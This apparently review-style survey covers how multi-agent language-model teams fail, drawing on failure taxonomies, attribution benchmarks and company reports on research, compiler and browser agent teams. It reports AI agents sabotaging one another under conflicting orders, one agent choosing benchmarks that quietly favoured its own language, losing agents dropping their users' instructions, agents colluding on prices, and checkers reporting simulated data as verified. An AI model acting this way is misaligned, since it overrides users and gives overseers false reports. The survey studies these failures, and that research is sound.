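The conflicts in these experiments include contradictory facts, incompatible edits and incompatible goals. Each needed a different remedy.

Agents can resolve conflicting claims by rechecking the evidence. In one maze, Gemini 2.5 Flash insisted that a square was a wall. Grok 3 mini replied that Gemini's earlier description of its map showed a path there, and Gemini checked the map and corrected itself. Davidson and colleagues found that pairs running the same model had 40% lower odds of any disagreement than mixed pairs. Fewer disagreements aren't necessarily an advantage, since two copies of a model may accept the same mistake.

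Agents make incompatible edits when they change the same thing without a workable agreement. Agents arranging group bookings overrode another user's request at least once in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. Some of the successful programming pairs avoided such clashes by assigning exact line ranges that both agents confirmed. In others, one agent offered alternative plans that specified what each would do, and the other chose one. These patterns were rare. Khatua and colleagues recommend making promises easier to check, for example by including the promised function's exact inputs and outputs in the message.

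When agents have incompatible goals, evidence and careful editing cannot satisfy everyone. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different language. At first, none of them knew about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work.

Outcomes differed widely between models, each of which was tested in 120 four-hour runs. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, meaning all three agents agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent shut out the others or the agents never reached a settlement. Other runs ended because all but one agent gave up.

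The 98% figure doesn't show everything that happened during the runs. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, an agent won by force and then reversed what it had done, so the run counts as a truce. An agent that is better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action faster, and may do harm before it reconsiders.

Agents could reach a truce once they realised that the others were following conflicting orders and weren't hostile. In many of these runs they apologised in shared files, cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. A single agent with all three orders could have noticed the contradiction before changing anything.

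In several runs, Mythos 5 agents chose a programming language by testing which ran fastest. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but were likely to favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions, although the choice of language was up to the users.

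## What annotated failure records show

Khatua and colleagues learned why their programming agents failed to coordinate by reading 50 failed runs. Other researchers have studied many more failures, mostly in systems that developers built for general use. People read some traces, agree on a list of failure types, and mark which ones occur in each trace. A language model then applies the same list to many more traces than anyone has time to read. The counts show which failures are common, but they are weaker evidence about what causes them.

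### How people and models label a trace

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. It covers over 1,600 traces from seven open-source systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, working on programming, mathematics and general research questions. Six annotators read 150 of the traces closely with no preset list of failures, and built one from what they saw. Three of them then labelled small batches separately, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions.

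Their final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters because most failures are absent from most traces, so two careless annotators who rarely marked anything would still agree most of the time. If chance gave 80% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 would mean the annotators agreed on about 98% of decisions. They had just worked out the definitions together, though, so people who had only the written definitions would probably agree less.

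Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 label the remaining traces, using the definitions and some examples. Its labels matched the human ones 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had also marked 83% of the failures it reported. The large counts therefore probably miss about a quarter of the failures, and about one label in six is wrong.

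Newer models also miss failures. For *MASIF* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 1,828 traces, and two people then checked 45 of them. They found 21 failures that the model had missed, but only five of these were found by both people, so human readers miss many failures too. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that model judges given identical inputs can disagree about why a run failed.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

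Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups. A run can have several labels, and the percentages below are shares of all labels, not of runs.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not noticing that the task is finished | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
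| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Task verification (24%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
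| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

In two of the three most common failure modes, agents keep going when they should stop. In one trace from AG2, a framework for building conversations between agents, a pair of agents solved a mathematics problem, but the agent that had posed it kept prompting the other to continue. The software sent this prompt automatically whenever it didn't recognise a final answer, so a model that was better at mathematics might have got stuck in the same way.

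In one example of disobeyed requirements, a user asked ChatDev for a two-player chess game that accepts standard notation, such as "Ke8", and the agents wrote one that takes pairs of board coordinates. Reviewing agents also checked chess programs superficially. They looked at whether the code compiled but didn't test it against the rules of chess, so they approved programs with faults that a user would meet within a few moves.

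In the example of withheld information, one agent could use a phone application and a supervisor agent had the user's login details. The phone agent learned what form the username had to take but didn't tell the supervisor, which kept supplying the wrong username until the task failed. The supervisor could also have asked what was wrong, so the same trace shows a failure to ask for clarification.

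Withheld information is the rarest failure mode in the table, but it was the main reason groups chose wrongly in the hidden-profile experiments by Li and colleagues. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. Withholding is also hard to see in a trace, because the annotator has to notice that a message is missing. Li and colleagues had planted the facts and knew who held each one, while an annotator reading 15,000 lines of log has to work out what an agent knew and who needed it.

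### Failures that a single agent also makes

Most of these failure modes can occur with a single agent. Only ignoring another agent's input and withholding information require a second agent, and together they make up less than 3% of the labels. Adding disobeyed roles, restarted conversations and missing requests for clarification, which can also occur with one agent and a user, brings the total to about 13%. The largest mode under "misalignment between agents" is a mismatch between an agent's action and its own reasoning, which doesn't require a second agent either.

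*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses the taxonomy to label 310 runs of an agent that investigates faults in computer systems. On average, the agent found 75.5% of what it was looking for with Gemini-3-Flash, 28.6% with Kimi-K2 and 12.4% with GPT-OSS-120B.

Kimi-K2 acted against its own reasoning in 92% of its failed runs, and it often stopped just before solving the problem or continued indefinitely. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the conversation in 24% of runs, sometimes including the alerts it had set out to investigate. Gemini-3-Flash mostly failed by declaring success without adequate proof. Sebin and colleagues recommend three safeguards that don't require a second agent: the surrounding software should detect loops, decide when to stop, and require evidence, such as a cleared alert, before accepting that a fault is fixed.

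Cemri and colleagues didn't run a single agent on the same tasks, so their counts don't show whether teams and single agents fail equally often, or whether using a team changes the number of loops. Kim, Gu and colleagues counted errors in both, but used only four broad categories. A comparison using the full taxonomy would also need care because, as *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out, some failure modes can occur only if agents communicate. A system whose agents don't communicate would look better on those modes simply because it had no messages to ignore.

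### The same failures in successful runs

A failure that appears in most failed runs may be just as common in successful ones. Repeated steps are the clearest example. Over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained them, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found them in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs but only 59% of its failed ones. An engineer investigating a fault often has to repeat a measurement to see whether a repair worked. The most common label in the table could therefore include much sensible behaviour.

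Sebin and colleagues call incorrect checking the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, although their closing list includes it among the flaws an agent can recover from.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared failed debates with successful ones. They labelled 3,211 failed debates between open models on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming, then 500 successful ones. The model labelling the successful debates didn't know how they had ended, and it found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

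| Kind of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |
| Failing to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful teams make as many mistakes as failed ones but correct them. The first two rows are good evidence that the two groups make similar numbers of mistakes. The last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because a debate that ends on a wrong answer has by definition failed to recover. The evidence on early agreement has a similar problem, since a reader is more likely to call an agreement premature when the agreed answer is wrong.

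On questions that require linking several facts, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team size from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer.

### Repairs, and whether better models would be enough

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems. In AG2, they first rewrote the prompt to include a checking step, then replaced the pair of agents with a solver, a coder and a verifier. In ChatDev, they first changed the role descriptions so that only a senior agent could end a discussion, because a junior one had been closing discussions early. They then changed the structure so that work continued until the technical chief approved it, up to a maximum number of rounds. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

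| | AG2 mathematics, GPT-4 | AG2 mathematics, GPT-4o | ChatDev, whole programs | ChatDev, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8 | 84.3 | 25.0 | 89.6 |
| Better prompts | 89.8 | 89.0 | 34.4 | 90.3 |
| New structure | 85.5 | 88.8 | 40.6 | 91.5 |

Every repair helped a little. In AG2, better prompts did at least as well as adding a third agent. ChatDev's apparently larger gain on whole programs, from 8 to 13 successes out of 32, could be partly luck because the sample is so small. ChatDev's new structure also allows more rounds of work, and a single agent given those rounds might have improved too.

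After the repairs, ChatDev still failed on most of the programs. Cemri and colleagues infer that teams need deeper structural changes, and that better models alone won't be enough. They compare agent teams with human organisations, in which capable people can still fail badly if the organisation is poorly designed.

The records don't establish the conclusion, although the comparison is reasonable. A system that still fails after two small repairs may have a bad structure or a weak model, and the experiment varied the structure much more than the model. The taxonomy is also biased towards structural explanations, because it has no label for an agent that can't do its part. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting faults in agent teams, adds categories for lack of ability and for errors inherited from earlier steps.

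Sebin and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal. With the same kind of agent and task, failed runs averaged 5.3 different failure modes with GPT-OSS-120B and 2.6 with Gemini-3-Flash, which also had far fewer failed runs. Poor checking remained even with Gemini. This is consistent with a weaker version of the claim, that better models remove many failures but a system still needs outside checks on when work is finished.

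### Naming the agent and the step

A developer who wants to fix a failed run needs to know where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a test of locating the error in 184 logs of failed runs. Most of the logs are short and come from teams that a program assembled for each question. The other 58 are much longer and come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code.

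One study defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, the earliest counts as the cause. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers before discussing them.

GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once, named the right agent 53.5% of the time. It was better at finding the right step when it read the log one step at a time, but even then it succeeded only 14.2% of the time, barely above the 11.6% expected from guessing. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tried current models on part of the same test:

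| | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 53% | 13% | 54% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 31% | 20% | 34% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Current models are much better, but they still miss the step in about half of the short logs and nearly two-thirds of the long ones. Judging from the percentages, the long-log results cover only 28 runs, so the two Claude models differ there by a single run.

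Part of the difficulty is that the logs record what agents wrote but not what they read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, recorded both for 220 failures. With complete traces, their best method that only reads the record named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy on steps fell to 17%. Rerunning parts of the task to test its guesses raised accuracy on steps from 30.3% to 33.3%. About a fifth of the failures came from a single programming agent, where the method had to name a component, such as the planner, instead of an agent. It did no better on these, so the difficulty isn't limited to teams.

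Which agent and step count as the cause of a failure also depends on the convention used. Suppose one agent invents a closing date for the merger at step 4, and a reviewer responsible for checking dates approves it at step 6. Zhang, Yin and colleagues would blame the first agent, because correcting step 4 would have saved the report, while Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer, because the team could still have recovered until step 6. Both answers are sensible, and a developer might want to fix both steps. *DoVer* (2025), which tests an explanation by editing the suspect step and replaying the run, also starts from the observation that many failures can be repaired in more than one way.

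In their first round, Chen and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. A model that scored 100% would be matching labels that people settled by discussion after first disagreeing.

### Evidence that nobody used

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs, nearly all from Who&When, to find where each error entered and what happened to it afterwards. In 68 of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the trace before the run failed. In 41 of those 68, an agent had the evidence in its context and never mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

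In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected a loop and made a new plan. The new plan changed the next action but kept the false assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

Of these errors, 42% began as wrong decisions made with adequate information, 26% as invented facts or results, 11% as misread or dropped observations, and only 8% as faulty coordination. Most were therefore errors that an agent working alone could also make. Teamwork had more effect on how errors spread, since one agent commonly passed a mistaken belief to another, which acted on it.

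Wang and colleagues also found five kinds of origin among the 44 runs they gave the MAST label for incorrect checking, so it is hard to tell from a single label how a failure began. In some runs, the checker approved an invented fact, which requiring sources might have prevented. In others, it approved a good answer to the wrong question, because the manager had garbled the task when handing it over. In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure.

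Claude did all the labelling, and no one has checked a sample by hand, so the exact shares are provisional. In 59% of the Who&When runs, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label, although Claude and the human annotators were answering slightly different questions.

Another of their findings comes from a text search of the logs, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Of the 58 Magentic-One runs, 26 ended when the model provider's content filter blocked the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Who&When attributes 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the web browser. An earlier mistake might have made some of these runs fail anyway, but a high score on the long logs still partly reflects blaming an agent for a crash.

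Because studies also re-read existing traces, a recent paper may describe older failures. The automatically assembled teams in Who&When ran on GPT-4o. *MASIF* took 1,048 of its traces from Cemri and colleagues' collection, which mostly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It used current models to judge older agents.

### Bug reports

Some failures come from the software that connects agents to models and tools. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) examined 15,822 reports that developers had filed on the code-sharing site GitHub about five agent frameworks, and classified 5,669 of them as bugs. In *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), 22% of reports concerned bugs, 14% concerned infrastructure such as installation and testing, and 10% concerned problems with the agents themselves.

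*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examines 409 bugs that developers had fixed. The most bug-prone part was the layer that connects the framework to language models, which a single agent needs as much as a team does. Developers added or changed tests in only 47% of the fixes to that layer, so the same faults could easily return.

Other bugs affect the handover between agents. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes its opening example from a report on the CrewAI framework, in which a manager agent passed a structured record to a function that accepted only plain text, and the software rejected it. If the manager kept trying, an annotator could reasonably label the trace as repeated steps or a failure to ask for clarification, although the fix would be to change the code that handles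 the message.

Counts of reports don't give failure rates, because popular frameworks attract more reports and nobody records the runs that worked. The reports also miss the failures that are common in the annotated traces. A developer will report a rejected message, but sees no error to report when a team finishes normally with the wrong closing date.

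## Reports from large agent teams and systems in use

Companies that run agent teams have also published accounts of them, often on much larger tasks than those in the experiments. The accounts rarely compare the team with a single agent given the same task and resources, and companies choose which projects to write about. But the accounts describe in detail how developers divided the work and what went wrong. In June 2025, two companies that build agents drew opposite conclusions from such experience.

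### The dispute of 2025

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the Research feature of Claude, in which an orchestrator directs workers that search the web at the same time. The orchestrator writes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the software cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. The workers send back their findings, and the orchestrator decides whether to order more searches. A separate agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

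A team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and the smaller Sonnet 4 as workers scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test. The post doesn't give the scores themselves, but if the maximum was 100, the single agent can't have scored above 53, since a 90.2% gain would then exceed the maximum. The result may therefore fit the 45% rule, under which teams help mainly where one agent often fails. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing the search among its workers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

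Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. The 90.2% gain came from a different test, so these figures don't show how much of it was due to tokens. But they suggest that the gain may have come from using more tokens rather than from using a team, since by Anthropic's averages a team uses almost four times as many tokens as one agent. A single agent might have used the same number just as well by saving notes and starting again with an empty context, but Anthropic doesn't report trying that. Anthropic also reports that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget.

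Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued against multi-agent systems in "Don't Build Multi-Agents", a post by its co-founder Walden Yan. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, Yan wanted agents to share full traces, because a worker that receives only a short description of its subtask doesn't know what other agents have already decided. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan's example is a clone of the game Flappy Bird. If one agent makes the scenery and another makes the bird, each has to settle details that nobody specified, and the two parts may not fit together. Yan argued from examples like this one, not from measurements.

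The two posts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic also wrote that most programming tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Incompatible edits by two workers can break a program, whereas a duplicated search wastes money. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, compared the posts and found that both companies put much of their effort into giving each agent the right context.

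Anthropic's early failures support Yan's argument. When the orchestrator gave an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started 50 workers for simple questions. Anthropic fixed much of this by having the orchestrator give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear limits. The prompt now also sets how much effort each task gets. A simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison gets two to four workers, and complex research may get more than ten.

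### Where the two companies ended up

Ten months later, Cognition (2026) announced that it had built a few multi-agent designs into Devin. Its blog describes them as a narrower class of system in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that several agents may investigate, advise or review, but only one changes the code.

ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarises three such designs: a coding agent with a separate reviewer, a small, fast model that consults a larger one on hard problems, and a manager that delegates work. The reviewer finds about two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe. That is useful if the reports are right, but the figures don't include false alarms. They also don't show how many of the bugs the coding agent would have found by reviewing its own work, the comparison that mattered in the experiments on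 checking.

Cognition's product lets several agents write code at once, which is more than its slogan suggests. The company's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes how one Devin divides a large task among others, each of which works on its own virtual machine, runs tests and reports back. The first Devin alone is responsible for resolving conflicts and combining the results.

Anthropic became more cautious. Its January 2026 guide warns that developers often use teams where a single agent would perform better (quoted in panicdev, 2026, *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*). Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest design that could work, which for most purposes is an orchestrator with short-lived workers. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, works much as Cognition recommends. The main agent writes and edits the code itself and sends workers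 to search large codebases or look into separate questions.

The same guide describes how several designs fail. A reviewer whose only instruction is to check whether the output is good will approve almost anything. An orchestrator can lose important details after several handovers. Agents that share a store of findings can keep responding to one another without getting closer to an answer, so the guide recommends a time limit or a rule that stops the work after several rounds with no new findings. Anthropic bases this advice on experience and gives no failure counts, though the problems closely resemble those in the annotated traces.

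Both companies now favour designs in which many agents can read the same thing but few can write to it. Their agreement is some evidence for this rule because they started from opposing positions, but neither has published a controlled test of it.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic came closer to a controlled test in August 2026, in the same set of trials as its hidden-profile and conflicting-orders tests. Forty-five agents received the same prompt, which asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and all of them could use a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic also ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. These are the results with Claude Mythos Preview:

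| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |
| Where they looked | Wherever they chose | Assigned parts of the core code |

The coordinating agents seem to have been three times as efficient, but about half of their finds were outside the core code, where the independent agents weren't supposed to look. Anthropic concludes that the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw within the core code. Dividing all 27 million of the coordinating agents' tokens by half their finds gives roughly 200,000 tokens per flaw, which still favours them somewhat, but a rate based on only 21 finds is too uncertain for that gap to mean much.

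Anthropic's graph also counts tokens "sampled", which normally means tokens that a model writes. If it means that here, the figures leave out the tokens that agents read from the forum, and there could be many of these with 45 agents posting to it.

The comparison changes two things, because the coordinating agents could both talk to each other and choose where to search. Independent agents with the same choice might have found many of the easier flaws outside the core code. Anthropic reports that the coordinating agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and it expects this to beat uncoordinated search in future. It's hard to tell how much the tools or the specialisation contributed without a test of agents that can choose where to search but can't communicate.

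Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the methods complement each other. That is a small share of 266 but more than half of the 21 that the independent agents found. If those 21 were a fair sample of the flaws in the core code, the coordinating agents found about 57% of them. The true share is probably lower, because easy flaws are more likely to turn up in both searches. Someone trying to secure a program would therefore have good reason to run both methods.

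Flaw-hunting also needs little coordination because, as Anthropic points out, an agent that misses a bug doesn't spoil another agent's work. The choice of model may have mattered more than the forum. A coordinating team running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, less than a sixth as many as the Mythos Preview team.

### Teams that build a game

Anthropic tested closer cooperation by asking teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each team had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. The agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody has to merge into the main version.

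Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the teams merged and how much the agents shared files. An agent's sharing score for a file is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote, so an agent that wrote 90% of a file scores 10%. Anthropic then averaged each agent's scores across its files, giving more weight to files where more of the code was the agent's own.

Teams running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, and the agents abandoned many of these after they conflicted. The fraction merged fell steeply as these teams grew. Teams running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only teams running Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, had a high merge rate while their agents also did a fair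 amount of work on the same files.

Merging is a limited measure of teamwork, and it didn't lead to good games. All the teams' games ran at the wrong speed for people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. Sonnet 5's teams merged well but did badly in the shared-budget test by Paliskara and colleagues, so an agent can evidently be good at combining code but bad at deciding which work should come first.

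Some teams had assigned roles and others had a chief executive agent whose orders everyone was supposed to follow, but neither arrangement made much difference. Paliskara and colleagues found that a leader helped, but their leader had a clear quantity to maximise. Here the leader needed to know what makes a game enjoyable, and being put in charge doesn't give an agent that knowledge.

### Identical agents making identical choices

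In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same moment. Eighteen of them each created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

Repeated names are harmless, but agents can waste a lot of work by making the same larger choices. When Anthropic asked a team of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents were able to discuss their plans, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. Such a team explores a much narrower range of ideas than its size suggests, just as copies of a model with correlated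 errors contribute fewer independent votes.

Similar agents may also fail to compete when a designer expects them to. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Copies that coordinate this easily on prices may make poor rivals or critics.

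All of these agents were Claude models, usually with the same prompt, and Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more. The builders of a compiler and a web browser found that giving agents different tasks or starting points is an easy way to create some of that variety.

### A compiler from sixteen agents

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how sixteen Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. There was no orchestrator, and each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software accepted one file and the other agent had to choose again. The agents then merged their changes, ran tests and removed the claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but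 the agents could usually resolve them.

The resulting compiler had about 100,000 lines of code, could build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Each new session began with an empty context, so agents kept notes on progress and failed approaches for later sessions. Agents also couldn't track time and would run tests for hours, so Carlini gave them a quick option that ran 1% or 10% of the tests. The sample varied between agents to cover different tests, but each agent always got the same one so it could check whether it had broken something.

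Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Work on the Linux kernel was much harder to divide because the only test was whether the kernel built and ran. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so they made no more progress than one agent would have.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler known to work. A new test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and the agent could narrow it down by returning some of them to GCC. This let different agents look for different bugs. Some files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to search for faulty pairs.

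This solution came from a person who noticed that the task could no longer be divided and changed the tests, not from discussion among the agents. Carlini reports putting most of the effort into tests and the surrounding software, which may explain the "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026). The agents also had a nearly perfect source of feedback, which few projects can offer. A team writing a merger report, for example, has no known-good version to compare it with paragraph by paragraph.

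The compiler still had serious limits. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, its assembler and linker were unreliable, and its most optimised output ran less efficiently than GCC's unoptimised output. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Stricter automatic tests helped, but Carlini couldn't remove all the limits. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, was generally impressed by the code and argued that design becomes more important as AI automates implementation.

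Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. The improvement with Opus 4.6 shows how much the model mattered. The team's effect is harder to judge because there was no comparable run with one agent. Its most certain benefit is speed, since sixteen agents took two weeks and one agent working at the same pace would have needed about 32 weeks.

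### A browser from hundreds of agents

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, tried a larger project, a web browser written from scratch. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that hundreds of agents worked for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. A longer account, Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the designs that Cursor tried along the way:

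| Design | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| One agent with a detailed plan | It lost track and declared success far too early |
| Equal agents sharing one status file | They waited for access and avoided hard tasks |
| A planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge | The slowest worker held everyone up, and plans changed too late |
| One lead agent that planned continuously | It had too many duties, stopped other agents and did their work itself |
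| Planners, subplanners and workers | Cursor kept this design |

In the second design, an agent had to lock the status file before changing it. Some agents left it locked after their changes, and others failed while holding the lock. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Replacing the lock with a check for recent changes reduced waiting, but no agent took responsibility for difficult parts of the browser, so the team kept making small, safe edits.

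Carlini's sixteen agents had also used locks and no hierarchy, with much better results. One likely reason is that each compiler task had its own claim file, so an agent had to wait only if it tried to claim the same task as another, whereas Cursor's agents all needed the same file. The compiler project also had hundreds of ready-made tests, each of which defined a job, while somebody had to decide what the browser needed next. The two projects used different models too, so comparing them doesn't show how much any one of these differences mattered.

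In Cursor's final design, a planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which may do the same. Workers each take one task, work on their own copy of the code and never communicate with one another. When a worker finishes, the planner that requested the task receives a note on what the worker did, what it found and any remaining concerns.

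Cursor also removed some of its checks. It had added an agent to inspect and merge all the workers' changes, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Cursor had also required every change to be free of errors, so a single typo could halt the whole system, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. Cursor began allowing small errors to pass, expecting another agent to fix them soon. Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady, but recommends a final repair pass before any release.

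Stricter checking reduced output so much that Cursor preferred to repair mistakes later, which is an unusual result for a design promoted as a way for agents to catch one another's mistakes. That choice makes sense for an experimental browser, where anyone can undo a bad change, but it would be a poor rule for agents that send payments or book urgent appointments.

At its peak, the system recorded about 1,000 changes an hour, and it made 10 million tool calls over the week. These figures measure activity, and a team that kept undoing its own work could produce similar ones. Lin says that the browser was never meant for outside users and that Cursor expected imperfect code. The agents also used some existing libraries despite the instruction to build from scratch, which Lin attributes to unclear wording. The instructions for a later run listed the libraries to avoid. The project was still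 much more than a toy. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, had recently predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029.

Lin attributes more of the system's behaviour to its prompts than to its models or its structure. A planner told to "generate many tasks" produced only a few, while one asked for 20 to 100 produced far more ambitious plans. Vague goals also wasted more effort with hundreds of agents. Agents told only to implement web standards spent time on features that hardly any site uses.

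### Success without coordination

A large team can succeed even if its agents gain nothing from working together. Suppose that 10,000 agents each look for a proof of the same theorem, and that a computer can check any proof they find. One correct proof is enough, because the checker will reject the rest. If each agent working alone has one chance in 2,000, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

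1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 = 0.993

If a single agent has practically no chance of succeeding, however, the agents may need to build on one another's partial results. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need a control group with the same number of agents but no communication between them. Neither the compiler project nor the browser project had one.

### What teams cost in production

According to Anthropic's January 2026 guide, as reported by Coleman (2026) in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, a team uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task. Teams use the extra tokens to give several agents the same background, send messages and summarise results for the next agent. The range includes the roughly fourfold difference implied by Anthropic's 2025 averages, which covered whatever tasks people happened to give each kind of system.

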